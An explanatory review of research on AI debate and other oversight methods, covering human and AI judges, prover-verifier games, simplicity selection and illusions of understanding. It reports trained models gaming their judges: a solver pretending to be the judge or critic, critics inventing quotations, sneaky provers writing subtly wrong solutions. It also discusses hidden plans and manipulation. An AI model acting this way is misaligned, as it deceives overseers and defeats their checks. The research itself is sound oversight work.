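The largest recent experiment with human judges studied people who lacked expertise in the subject being debated. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited about 690 people online and analyzed 507 responses after excluding, among others, people who failed an attention check or finished too quickly. All participants spoke English as their first language and were told not to look anything up. The questions covered ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror molecules, nuclear fusion and imaging black holes, with ten narrower questions on each.

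Each question paired a true statement with a false one. In a pair about American policy on supersonic passenger aircraft in the 1970s, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, which constrained an existing market. The false one was that it funded exploratory research and gave up when this proved unviable. In the debate, the honest side pointed out that Concorde began commercial service in 1976. Its opponent replied that nobody can ban something that doesn't functionally exist.

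Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, each with three turns of up to 100 words. Before and after the debate, participants chose a statement and said how confident they were, so the researchers could see whose mind had changed. The researchers also asked participants about the broader topic, for example whether people have ever built reliable supersonic aircraft, and aimed for roughly equal numbers who were right and wrong about it.

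Different participants took part in each of five conditions:

| Condition | Correct before | Correct after debate or consultancy | Correct after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | |
| Debate, then a different question on the same topic | 50.6% | 58.4% | |
| Debate, then discussion with other people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

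The rise from 41.3% to 57.6% was the only statistically significant change in the table. The pattern of changes shows that people in that group were not simply guessing again, which would also have raised their accuracy because they started well below 50%. Of the 54 people who began with the wrong answer, 19 corrected it, while only 4 of the 38 who began with the right answer abandoned it. Under consultancy, 16 of 39 corrected a wrong answer and 18 of 41 abandoned a right one. These people tended to follow the consultant whether or not it was telling the truth, and their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

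A fairer estimate of debate's effect combines all three groups who read a debate and then answered the same question again. Their accuracy rose by 16, 11 and 4 percentage points, and their combined accuracy rose from about 48% to 59%. Debate therefore helped, but these judges were still wrong about four times in ten.

Irving and colleagues worried in 2018 that judges might believe whatever they already wanted to. Here the debate often overcame a mistaken belief. People who began with a false belief about the broader topic improved more than others, from 20% to 44% accuracy, but were still wrong more often than right.

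The judges' confidence after the debate was a useful sign of their accuracy. When Carro and colleagues kept only the judgments with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, accuracy rose from about 61% to 75%, but only 28% of the judgments remained. A developer could use such a cutoff to decide which verdicts to act on, as long as the debaters had not learned to inspire false confidence.

The questions were unfamiliar but simple in structure. Each depended on a fact, and no judge had to follow a long argument or combine many pieces of evidence. Carro and colleagues acknowledge this and add that they wrote the statements themselves without having experts verify them. Their debaters had no certified quotes to offer, so judges often had to decide which confident account of the facts sounded more credible.

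### Discussing the verdict

In one condition, two to four participants who had read a debate met in an online chat for three to ten minutes, with a researcher keeping the discussion moving. The discussion made them more confident but not more accurate.

In the hybrid condition, one person talked with two AI models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, without knowing what they were talking to. Each model had a demographic persona and one of the two statements to defend, and messages were limited to 50 words. Accuracy rose by only about three points during the discussion, which could easily be chance, while average confidence rose from 71 to 76. Because one model always had to defend the false statement, this was closer to a second debate, and it doesn't show how well a person would do with AI assistants that are trying to help.

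Voting worked better than discussion. Carro and colleagues took judges who had read the same debate and, after the experiment, put them into groups of three. The majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to confident judges raised the final figure to 65.3%. The judges didn't need to talk to each other, so nobody could talk anyone else out of a correct answer.

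### The same debates before AI judges

Carro and colleagues also gave the debates to AI models weaker than Claude Opus 4.5. Many already answered most questions correctly without them, which left little room for improvement. After reading the debates, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose significantly, from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this could be due to chance, and three other commercial models barely changed. The small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, no better than a coin toss.

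The researchers instructed judge models to hold a true or false belief about the broader topic. Debate tended to push Claude Sonnet 4 further toward the belief it was given. Its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with a true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with a false one. Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, improved from 3.5% to 20.2% when it started with a false belief.

These results are hard to interpret because each model was told to answer from its assigned perspective unless it was given strong enough reasons to change its mind. A model that kept its false belief may just have been following instructions. The results without assigned beliefs avoid this problem, but they mostly concern facts that the judge already knew.

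When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate as a panel of judges, a copy in the minority tended to switch to the majority's answer. Copies that were alone in holding the correct answer abandoned it 25.8% of the time, while copies that were alone in holding the wrong answer corrected it only 17.7% of the time. Requiring the panel to agree lowered accuracy from 49% to 44%. Increasing a panel from three judges to seven made no significant difference.

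Panels of different models did better. With seven varied judges, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. These judges also had different demographic personas, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the models or the personas caused the improvement. But identical models are likely to make the same errors, and adding more of them can't correct those errors.

### Asking the experts to agree

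Jiang and colleagues propose giving the judge less to decide. In their alternative, disagreement resolution, two AI experts work together to find the right answer:

1. Each expert gives an answer and an argument.
2. Each reads the other's argument and identifies the crux, the particular premise or step that they disagree about.
3. Each decides whether to keep its answer or adopt the other's, and explains why.
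4. They repeat this until they agree or have taken five turns.
5. The judge reads the exchange and chooses an answer.

The argument for this method is simple. Suppose a very weak judge can only guess between two experts who disagree. In a debate, where neither expert may switch, the judge is right half the time. If the experts can switch, the judge's accuracy is roughly

P(both right) + ½ × P(still disagree)

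This is more than one half whenever the experts are more likely to agree on the right answer than on the wrong one.

The researchers tested this on graduate-level multiple-choice questions from three benchmarks. They kept 620 cases in which two expert models disagreed and exactly one was right. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, could read every question but rarely answered correctly on their own. The difficulty therefore came from missing expertise and hard reasoning, not from hidden information.

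| Average accuracy | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as experts | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking as experts | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Two separate arguments, no interaction | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |

Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of experts, judge and benchmark. Debate also did poorly in absolute terms, given that one of the two experts was always right and picking between them at random would have given 50% accuracy. The judges did better when they read two separate arguments than when the experts answered each other, so in these tests the exchange seems to have made it harder to tell which expert was right.

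But the judges contributed very little to the success of disagreement resolution. The experts reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and the judge then almost always accepted their answer. The 62.1% accuracy mostly measures how often the experts agreed on the right answer. Always choosing the stronger expert's first answer would have scored 64.6%, but a judge would have to know which expert was stronger. When the final answer was wrong, it was usually because both experts had agreed on it.

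Jiang and colleagues assume that the experts generally follow instructions and reason reliably, and they say dishonest models would leave both methods similarly vulnerable. But debate was designed for models that might be dishonest, and its rules at least reward one debater for exposing the other's lie. Two experts who are supposed to agree have no such incentive, and a judge who accepts nearly every agreement would not catch their lies.

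The advantage also depended on how strong the judge was. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the experts, disagreement resolution beat debate by 6.3 points on average for the weakest judges, but did worse than debate by 3.7 and 2.8 points for the two stronger groups. Apparently, stronger judges could learn from a dispute that only confused weaker ones.

### When debaters learn what the judge likes

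Of the experiments above, only the one by Arnesen and colleagues used debaters trained in debate. Trained debaters are a harder test for a judge, because during training they gradually learn which arguments the judge accepts.

In the 2026 mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues, this pressure led the solver, when there was no critic, to add comments to its solutions in which it pretended to be the judge or a critic. Less than a third of the way through training, it did this about 90% of the time. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the solver did not develop these tricks.

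Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before it answered and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words, so it was unlikely to solve the problems itself. Without a critic, the solver learned to exploit this judge even faster. Adding a critic helped, and letting the solver reply to the critic helped further. With both, accuracy nearly matched the normal judge's accuracy with a critic alone. The normal judge had gained nothing from the solver's reply.

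The debaters' arguments did not become more honest, however. With the weak judge, the critic often invented quotations or falsely said that the solver had misread the problem, and the solver answered with accusations in capital letters. The solver's mathematics still improved. In another experiment that Kenton and colleagues describe, the critic also learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections while the solver's accuracy rose. Giving a correct solution was apparently still the solver's best chance of winning, even though the judge was often misled.

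In another test, Kenton and colleagues trained a critic using the correct answers. It learned to say accurately whether a solution was right, but improved only slowly when its task was to convince the judge of the right verdict. They suspect that the judge was too hard to persuade or too inconsistent for the critic to learn from. The judge also had to rule on the final answer, which can be right even when a step is flawed, so a judge that saw the flaw might still have had to solve the problem.

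In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment studied this pressure with a method that takes less compute than training. For each question, the researchers generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. They then selected the ones a weaker judge rated highest, which imitates the effect of training without changing the model. The tasks were programming problems, logic puzzles and formal proofs in Lean.

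On the programming problems, choosing the solutions that the judge liked best reduced accuracy without a critic but improved it with one. Adding a rebuttal improved accuracy further on programming and logic but reduced it on Lean proofs. The solver's extra time to think explained the benefit of debate on the proofs, but not on the other tasks. Selecting the most persuasive critiques made no detectable difference, so an ordinary critic seemed to be enough.

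The main results cover only 28 questions, and the debaters could not reason privately before they spoke. A critic would often announce several flaws, realize they were not flaws, and only then find a real one. By then, the judge had good reason to distrust the critic.

### Replacing people with AI judges

Irving and colleagues proposed training models to predict human verdicts. The AI judges in these experiments were general-purpose models, so their failures do not show that the proposal would fail. But the failures do show that a general-purpose model is not a reliable replacement for a human judge. In the study by Carro and colleagues, people and models read debates from the same set, and debate corrected many of the people's mistakes but made several of the models less accurate.

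Human judges are not always more accurate than AI judges. Carro and colleagues discuss a 2025 study by Salman Rahman and others in which AI judges with assigned personas did better than people on claims about COVID-19 and climate change. In the 2024 Google DeepMind study, the researchers suggested that results may be inconsistent partly because judging a debate is unfamiliar to models trained to answer questions directly. Training the models on human verdicts might help, but would also teach them to repeat human errors.

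Before using an AI judge, a developer can run a test that Elasky and colleagues suggest, which uses problems with known answers to measure whether the critic is better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions and whether the judge checks the critic's claims. The developer needs to repeat the test as training continues, because a judge that does well against untrained debaters may do badly once they have learned its weaknesses. The test can't be run on proposals whose quality nobody can measure, so the developer has to assume that the judge behaves the same way on them as on the test problems.

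The accuracy a judge needs also depends on how its verdicts are used. In training, a judge can make many mistakes and still improve the solver, as long as better solutions win more often. Deciding whether to adopt a particular proposal requires more accuracy, since one false acceptance may cause serious harm. No judge in these experiments, human or AI, was nearly reliable enough for such decisions on questions it could not already answer itself.

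## Ways of making proposals simple enough to understand

If judges are unreliable on proposals they cannot assess, one response is to give them proposals simple enough to assess. But "simple" can mean that the proposal is short, that there is a short argument for it, or that it uses only ideas the judge already has.

### Short, easy to defend, or familiar

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, give an example of code that is short but hard to read. It is based on the bitonic sorter, which sorts a list by comparing items at positions fixed in advance and swapping some of them. The program is only about ten lines long, but for eight items it makes 24 comparisons, some of which put the larger item first even though the finished list runs from smallest to largest.

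Explaining why the code always sorts the list takes much longer than reading the code. One shortcut is the theorem that a fixed series of comparisons sorts every list if it sorts every list of zeros and ones. For eight items, the judge could then test all 256 lists of zeros and ones. But the theorem is one more unfamiliar idea, and a list of 1,024 items would need 2^1024 tests.

Anyone can understand each line of a national railway timetable, but there are thousands of lines, and showing that no two trains ever need the same track at once means checking them against each other. A neural network with billions of parameters is neither short nor familiar, but if it only controls the color of a desk lamp, there is a short argument that it is harmless. Making a proposal shorter may therefore leave it just as hard to judge.

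### Asking again until the judge understands

Simplicity selection relies on the judge to say when a proposal is too complex. It works as follows:

1. A person describes a job, and an AI system proposes a way to do it.
2. Two debaters argue over a proposition such as "this program does the job and is safe to run."
3. The judge answers "approved," "rejected" or "not understood."
4. If the judge approves the proposal, it goes ahead. If the judge rejects it, the system proposes something else. If the judge did not understand it, the system must offer a simpler way to do the same job.
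5. The process repeats until the judge approves something or the allowed attempts run out. In the second case, nobody adopts anything.

The motive is a worry that people might carry out plans they don't understand. In *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022), the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah considers a system that states plans but cannot act on them. To cause extinction, such a plan would have to be so complicated that the people executing it did not realize where it led. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is much more pessimistic, describes a superintelligence that sends megabytes of instructions to tiny machines, which then place trillions of atoms. No human could check what all the instructions were for. A judge using simplicity selection would answer "not understood," which would stop the plan, but there may be no simpler way to do the same job.

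A judge's answer of "not understood" resembles the plea of ignorance that Irving and colleagues allow debaters to make, but a debater has to defend that plea against an opponent and the judge doesn't. Judges can also think they understand a program when they don't. One way to check would be to have the judge predict what the program will do in a few cases before approving it.

The new verdict also complicates the scoring, because debate is zero-sum. Suppose the debater defending the proposal scores 1 if the judge approves it, −1 if the judge rejects it and *u* if the judge does not understand it, and the opponent scores the negative of this. A defender whose bad proposal is about to fail gains by confusing the judge whenever *u* is above −1. An opponent who is losing to a good proposal gains by confusing the judge whenever *u* is below 1. At least one debater therefore has a reason to confuse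 the judge for any value of *u*, and both do if *u* is between −1 and 1.

Setting *u* to −1 is the cautious choice because obscurity then never helps a bad proposal, but it lets an opponent block a good one by confusing the judge. Irving and colleagues suggest telling judges to punish misleading behavior that the other debater exposes, even if this leaves the original question unanswered. A similar rule could penalize whichever debater confused the judge, but a confused judge may not be able to tell which debater caused it.

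*Trust but Verify* (2026) gives language models a similar option to abstain. One model defends an answer, another examines it, and their exchange signals whether to report the answer or abstain. The method borrows its structure from interactive proofs, in which a weak checker questions a powerful prover. But it uses ordinary models without further training, so it lacks the mathematical guarantees of interactive proofs, as does a person's report of being lost.

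Judges who approve only what they are sure of may approve very little. A confidence cutoff made Carro and colleagues' human judges more accurate, but it also removed most of their judgments. Simplicity selection would send the cases below the cutoff back for another attempt.

### Limits on the length of a debate

A limit on length encourages simple proposals without requiring a third verdict. A system that cannot defend its proposal within the limit will tend to lose, so training favors proposals with short defenses.

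But the limit is less strict than it looks, because repeated halving, as in the prime-counting game, can fit even a very long argument into a short debate. The judge could therefore approve a proposal within the limit without being able to follow the full case for it.

Limits on debate length can also distort the choice between proposals. Wei Dai objected that they favor software whose merits are quick to explain, and Irving replied that this may be a bias toward answers people can trust. Their exchange didn't settle whether short debates would mislead people or only give them less precise answers.

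Choosing the proposal that is easier to explain can be a small mistake or a serious one. Suppose one payroll program runs in a second. Another takes three seconds but keeps each country's tax rules in a separate file, so that staff can change one set of rules without breaking the others. A debater can demonstrate the first program's speed in a sentence, but the benefit of separate files takes longer to explain. If the tax rules rarely change, choosing the faster program only misses a small advantage. If they change every year and the faster program breaks each time, the judge has confidently chosen the wrong one. An honest debater should then argue that the question needs a longer debate.

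Dai also noticed that keeping statements short to prevent manipulation conflicts with the theory of debate. The PSPACE result allows longer statements for longer questions. If statements have a fixed maximum length, the number of rounds has to grow instead, and it might become impractically large for a question about a novel or a large program. Irving agreed. Christiano thought short statements would help against manipulation but not solve the problem.

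### Penalties for length

Developers could instead allow long proposals but charge for them. For a program, the reward might be

p − λL

where p is the probability that the judge approves, L is the number of lines and λ is the price of each line. Suppose λ is 0.00001. A 4,000-line program with a 95% chance of approval earns 0.91, while a 1,000-line program with a 93% chance earns 0.92. The system does better by offering the shorter one.

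The size of the penalty is hard to set. At this level, the system would also delete 200 lines that guard against rare faults, unless those lines raised its chance of approval by more than 0.2 percentage points. A good opponent makes this less likely by pointing out the missing safeguards, which lowers the chance of approval. Without such an opponent, the penalty could lead the system to remove the code that matters most when something goes wrong.

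Shorter text can also be harder to follow. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model whose entire reasoning is "the answer is 5," which doesn't explain how the model reached that answer.

They tested how well weaker models could use the reasoning of 12 stronger ones. The data were 84,396 reasoning traces, the working that a model writes before it answers, on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law school admission puzzles. They gave two small models increasingly long opening sections of each trace and recorded how often the small models answered correctly. The table ranks five of the 12 stronger models, with 1 as the shortest or most helpful.

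| Model | Accuracy | Rank for short reasoning | Rank for helping weaker models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 4 | 11 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 10 | 1 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 2 | 12 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 12 | 2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 1 | 7 |

OpenReasoning-32B wrote more than eight times as much as Gemma-3-12B on average, and weaker models got more from its traces than from Gemma's. Length doesn't fully explain this, because the ranking for helpfulness stayed similar after the researchers adjusted for it. In three of the wordier models, between 16% and 31% of the steps nearly duplicated earlier ones. A penalty on repetition could remove these steps with little loss, but a penalty on total length would give a model no reason to cut them before cutting the explanation.

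This experiment measured whether a weaker model could finish the work, not whether it could notice a mistake in it. However, Roytburg and colleagues found some evidence that, in mathematics and logic, the more helpful traces were also easier for weak models to verify. The link was weaker for questions that depended on facts. They did not test human readers.

### A rival with a simpler proposal

Competition can push debaters toward simpler proposals without anyone having to set a penalty for complexity. In the vacation example, if the judge can compare any two destinations, Bob wins by naming a better one than Alice, so Alice can win only by starting with the best. If the rules instead let Bob win by offering a simpler proposal that does the same job, Alice has to start with the simplest one she can find. As in the original game, she would lose if she switched proposals later.

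The hard part is deciding whether two proposals do the same job. Suppose Alice offers a calendar program that makes every fourth year a leap year, except for century years that are not divisible by 400. Bob offers a simpler program that makes every fourth year a leap year, with no exceptions. A judge could test both programs on every year from 1901 to 2099 and find no difference, although they disagree about 2100.

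Alice can win by pointing to 2100, which her program correctly treats as not a leap year. The judge can easily check this case, but Alice has to find it first. In a large program, the one case that a simpler rival handles wrongly may be much harder to find. Computer scientists have proved that no procedure can tell, for every pair of programs, whether the two always behave the same way.

The judge also has to decide which proposal is simpler. Counting lines is easy, but it would favor the bitonic sorter over a longer program that the judge could follow. If simpler means easier to understand, the judge may have to study both proposals instead of one. Even the simpler proposal may be too hard for the judge to understand, either because both debaters missed a simple solution or because none exists. The judge then needs to be able to say so.

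### Training a strong model to write for a weaker reader

Kirchner and colleagues used a smaller model as the reader and trained a larger one to write solutions that it could check. This is called a prover-verifier game. They used grade-school mathematics problems with known answers and three roles:

- The verifier, a small model, predicts whether a solution is correct.
- The helpful prover, a large model, earns rewards for correct solutions that convince the verifier.
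- The sneaky prover, which is the same large model with different instructions, earns rewards for incorrect solutions that convince the verifier.

In each round of training, the researchers train a new verifier on correct and incorrect solutions from earlier rounds, then train the provers against it. In the ideal outcome, which real models only approximate, the helpful prover always produces correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and no prover of the same kind can get the verifier to accept an incorrect one.

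For comparison, the researchers also trained a model solely to get the right answer. Its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible, though the final answers were still correct. People who had 45 seconds to check each solution became slower and less accurate as this training went on.

Over the course of the prover-verifier game, people became faster and more accurate at checking the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, these solutions were more often correct than the model's original ones, which resembled human writing, and about as easy to check. This is good evidence that writing for a small model can also help people, at least when the mathematics is easy and they have little time. But the sneaky prover's mistakes became subtler, and people caught fewer of them, although that result came from a pilot study with design flaws.

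The sneaky role seems to matter. In another version, the researchers dropped the roles and rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier. The verifier became somewhat harder to fool, but a pilot test found no significant improvement in people's ability to judge the solutions.

The gap in computing power between the models also mattered. Training worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth as much as the prover. At a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the solutions were hard to read. The solutions were also hard to read when the two models were the same size, perhaps because the sneaky prover could predict the verifier's mistakes too easily. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out that better training settings would have fixed both problems.

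The helpful prover's solutions were readable, but it solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correctness, a loss known as the legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, report that accuracy fell from 80% to 60%. They avoid this loss by dividing the work between two models. A solver learns only to get the right answer, and a translator then rewrites its solution so that the verifier can check it, without changing the answer.

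On 1,024 test problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions 56.9%. Kim and Lee's version of the 2024 method scored 22.3%, which they note may be partly because its prover had no chance to reason before writing its proof. The translations generally became shorter and better organized, but nobody tested whether people found them easier to check. The models were also small and old.

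Both methods require training problems with known answers. The 2024 researchers hoped that a model trained on many subjects might also write clearly about questions whose answers nobody can check, but they tested their method on only one dataset. They also expected it to fail where people cannot put their reasons into words. For example, people easily recognize faces but struggle to explain how.

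A translator simplifies the explanation but leaves the proposal unchanged. This works for a mathematics problem because the answer is a single number, and anyone can see whether the translator kept it. If the proposal is a million-line program, someone still has to check that the simple explanation describes what the program does. Debate could help, since an opponent could point to a line of code that contradicts the explanation.

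### Shrinking the system without reading it

Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, proposes a way to simplify AI systems. MDL (minimum description length) measures simplicity by how much information it takes to specify something. Drexler assumes that AI systems have become able to improve other AI systems, and that nobody understands how they work.

Drexler would have developers ask such a system to produce the smallest system that can still learn, instead of the smarter one they would normally ask for. The system rewrites a copy of itself, making it as compact as possible while ensuring that it can still pass a broad set of tests after studying the relevant material. This should produce a capable learner that starts with very little knowledge.

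Pressure to keep the system small removes information it could easily learn later. The vocabulary of a particular language, for example, takes up a lot of space, is easy to teach, and can't be worked out by reasoning alone. Detailed plans for acting in the outside world should disappear too, because they depend on many such facts. Drexler points out that nobody has to find these plans first: "Needlessly complex structures need not be understood to be discarded."

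Developers would then teach separate copies only what they need for narrow jobs, such as designing aircraft. They could also reset a copy after each task so that it does not accumulate knowledge. Drexler suggests combining such specialists into larger systems, in which one specialist explains designs to users.

This approach does not require a judge to be able to read the system. But a small system can still be opaque, and the argument for its safety depends on what information it lacks. Drexler acknowledges that it may be extremely hard to tell what a system could infer from the material it studies. A hostile system might also hide a plan inside parts that it needs for its tasks. Drexler answers that rewriting could replace those parts with new, compact ones, and that developers could start from an earlier version that had caused no problems. This works only if they can find a version they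 have reason to trust.

Description length is also hard to define. Drexler suggests that a description could refer to algorithms in a library instead of spelling them out. Specifying one of 1,024 algorithms then takes only ten bits, even if the algorithm has a million lines that nobody understands. The choice of library therefore largely determines what counts as simple.

Drexler does not claim that these techniques alone ensure safety, because people could combine narrow, harmless specialists into a system with dangerous abilities. The proposal is meant to reduce risk while researchers look for more complete solutions.

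### Scoring every step of an argument

Barstad, a contributor to the online forum LessWrong, would apply simplicity requirements to the separate steps of an argument. The proposal, in *alignment with argument networks and assessment predictions*, works roughly as follows:

1. An AI system breaks its argument into a network of small steps, each with stated assumptions and a conclusion.
2. Another system predicts how human reviewers would respond to each step, including whether they would agree, how confident they would be and whether the step follows rules for clear argument.
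3. A scoring function combines these predictions with features of the whole network.
4. AI systems try to build high-scoring networks both for a claim and for its opposite.

A scoring function is unreliable if it can be made to give high scores to contradictory conclusions, a problem Barstad calls wiggle room. Debate also has two sides, but it normally explores one line of argument, while this method scores the whole network. The reviewers, real or simulated, judge each step separately. Ideally they don't know what the overall argument is about, so their opinion of its conclusion can't influence them.

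One way to keep steps simple is to allow only certain kinds. Each kind has a template with fixed wording and a few blanks, and a network that uses anything else scores zero. *What if Debate and Factored Cognition had a (mutated) baby?*, an unfinished draft that Barstad considers outdated, lists further measures of simplicity, such as a step's length, its number of nested clauses and the vocabulary a reader needs. It suggests that each step should take a reviewer about 3 to 30 minutes.

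The draft also proposes lower scores for networks that rely on long chains of reasoning. If a conclusion depends on 200 steps, and each independently has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is about 13%. A network scores better if several separate lines of argument support its conclusion, which also makes the argument more stable.

These rules give the system a reason to look for the argument that people will find easiest to follow, even if it reached the conclusion another way. For example, it could choose the clearest of the hundreds of known proofs of the Pythagorean theorem. It could also argue indirectly, by building a program, showing that the program works and then using its output.

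Barstad would also have AI systems design the scoring functions, which gives them an opportunity to favor conclusions they prefer. One safeguard is to limit the length of the function's code. A short function has little room for a list of favored conclusions, so in this case brevity makes deception harder. Another is to give the function no information about what the argument is about.

Low wiggle room does not guarantee the truth, because a scoring function could favor the same false conclusion every time. Breaking up an argument also does not always make it understandable because, as the draft acknowledges, a short step may depend on very complex concepts. In the published proposal, Barstad accepts that people may be unable to follow some arguments however finely an AI system divides them, but is cautiously optimistic that the system can often find another route.

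The method also needs accurate predictions of human judgment. Testing these predictions properly would mean showing people arguments written by an AI system, but Barstad wants to limit this because a superintelligent system might use the arguments to manipulate people. The test for contradictions works only if the systems try equally hard to argue for both sides, and Barstad leaves open how to ensure that they do.

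Finally, strict rules against ambiguity reduce the number of questions the method can answer. Barstad thinks low wiggle room may be achievable only in mathematics and computer science. "This program never deletes a file" might be a suitable claim to score, once everyone agrees on what counts as deleting. "This program is safe to run" would be much harder to score, because reviewers could agree with every step while meaning different things by "safe".

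## Whether selecting for simple proposals is sound

Simplicity selection, in which the judge keeps sending proposals back until one makes sense, rests on four premises:

1. At least one good proposal for the job is simple enough for the judge to understand.
2. The judge can tell real understanding from the feeling of it.
3. Asking repeatedly does not favor proposals that only look simple.
4. People can afford to give up the proposals that the judge rejects for being too complex.

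### Whether a good, simple proposal exists

Yudkowsky thinks no simple proposal exists for the job he cares about most. In *AGI Ruin*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit he co-founded, he argues that people will need AI for a "pivotal" act, one powerful enough to stop anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. If people could plan such an act themselves, they would not need the AI. The AI's plan will therefore depend on facts that it has worked out but its judges have not, so the judges cannot predict all the plan's effects. He compares them to someone in the thirteenth century who could study every part of a correct design for an air conditioner and still not see why the air comes out cold, because the design relies on laws of physics they have never heard of.

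A lesson might help this reader, though a simpler drawing would not. If a debater first showed them that air warms up when squeezed and cools when it expands, they could follow the rest. Teaching works when the judge lacks one or two facts that someone can demonstrate, but not when the judge would have to learn a whole science.

MIRI's essay also offers a partial reply, in which Yudkowsky says the problem is not impossible in principle. If people had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, with all the simple ideas that work, he thinks they could probably build a safe superintelligence in six months. His example of such an idea is the ReLU, a component of neural networks that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. For decades, most researchers used a more complicated function that worked much worse. He therefore accepts that good, simple proposals exist,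 but doubts that anyone will find them in time.

An AI system might find simple proposals sooner, but the ReLU, like the bitonic sorter, is easier to read than to justify. The formula doesn't show that large networks will train better with it, so researchers had to try it. If a proposal is too dangerous to try, the judge needs other evidence.

Christiano disagrees with Yudkowsky more directly in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He argues that in virtually every field of research and development, checking a solution is much easier than finding one. He also thinks that no single act has to be pivotal, because AI systems could reduce the danger through many smaller contributions, such as advancing safety research or demonstrating the risks convincingly. Smaller tasks are more likely to have solutions that people can understand.

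Cryptography is a difficult case for the claim that checking is easy. In an online discussion about using AI for safety research, one participant guessed that designing AES, a widely used cipher, took about a tenth of the effort that people had spent learning to recognize a good cipher. Nobody has yet proved that AES is secure. Checking a new cipher takes relatively little effort today because cryptographers spent decades discovering what can go wrong, and judges of AI plans have no comparable body of knowledge. *Can we safely automate alignment research* takes a middle position, arguing that some types of safety research are easier to evaluate than others. The claim that checking is easy may therefore hold for one job and fail for the next, and a developer will often not know which until the search has succeeded or failed.

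### The feeling of understanding

People often think they understand how something works until they have to explain it. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes how Rozenblit and Keil first demonstrated it in 2002. Participants rated how well they understood 48 things, such as zippers and can openers, on a seven-point scale. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. When they rated themselves again, their ratings fell, by an average of about half a standard deviation in two of the original studies.

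The drop was larger for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. This counts against selecting for simplicity, because programs and plans are mechanisms. Choosing expert judges may not solve the problem. Gaviria and Corredor cite a study in which graduates overestimated their ability to explain topics from their own field, but not everyday topics. They also cite evidence that people overrate their knowledge of a topic when they think others in their community understand it well. A judge may likewise overrate their own understanding when listening to two AI systems that clearly know the subject.

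Asking for simpler proposals could make the illusion worse. *The Flatland Fallacy* (2018) describes a bias in which simplistic explanations make people feel that they understand something complex. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* (2024) suggests that people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how its parts make it work. A judge who learns that a program sorts customer complaints by urgency may report understanding the program without knowing how it rates urgency.

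In *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding*, Kulgemeyer and Wittwer (2022) tested whether a clear but false explanation produces the same feeling of understanding as a true one. They showed 149 physics learners, most of whom knew little about the subject, one of two videos about force that were equally long and equally easy to follow. One video was correct. The other taught the misconception that a moving object stores force and stops when the force runs out, which fits the everyday experience of a bicycle slowing down when the rider stops pedaling. Both groups were equally convinced that they had understood the topic, although the group that watched the incorrect video had learned more misconceptions and less physics.

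In this experiment, the feeling of understanding did not indicate which explanation was true. The viewers were beginners, though, and nobody challenged the video. In a debate, an opponent could have asked why a hockey puck slides farther on smooth ice than on rough ice after the same push. If the puck stopped because it used up its stored force, how rough the ice is should make no difference.

Scientists have the same problem with their own subjects. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil, 2026) lists nine illusions, including the belief that causes can be described simply and a listener's belief that the person explaining something fully understands it. In the 1690s, someone asked Isaac Newton which of three dice outcomes was most likely. Newton calculated the right answer, but his explanation was wrong and would have led to wrong answers in slightly different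 versions of the problem.

Newton's mistake shows why judges should have to predict what a program will do before they approve it. For example, they could write down how they expect it to respond to ten unfamiliar inputs before the developers run it. If each prediction is a yes or a no, a judge who guesses has about a 1% chance of getting at least nine right. In *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, Heck (2026) recommends similar discipline for scientists, such as preregistration, which means recording a study's predictions and methods before collecting the data.

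Judges could also explain the proposal aloud, but *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (2023) reports that explaining even an unrelated phenomenon exposes the illusion of understanding. People's ratings of their own understanding may therefore drop partly because they become less confident in general, not because they have found a particular gap. Developers would learn more by scoring the explanation than by asking judges to rate themselves again.

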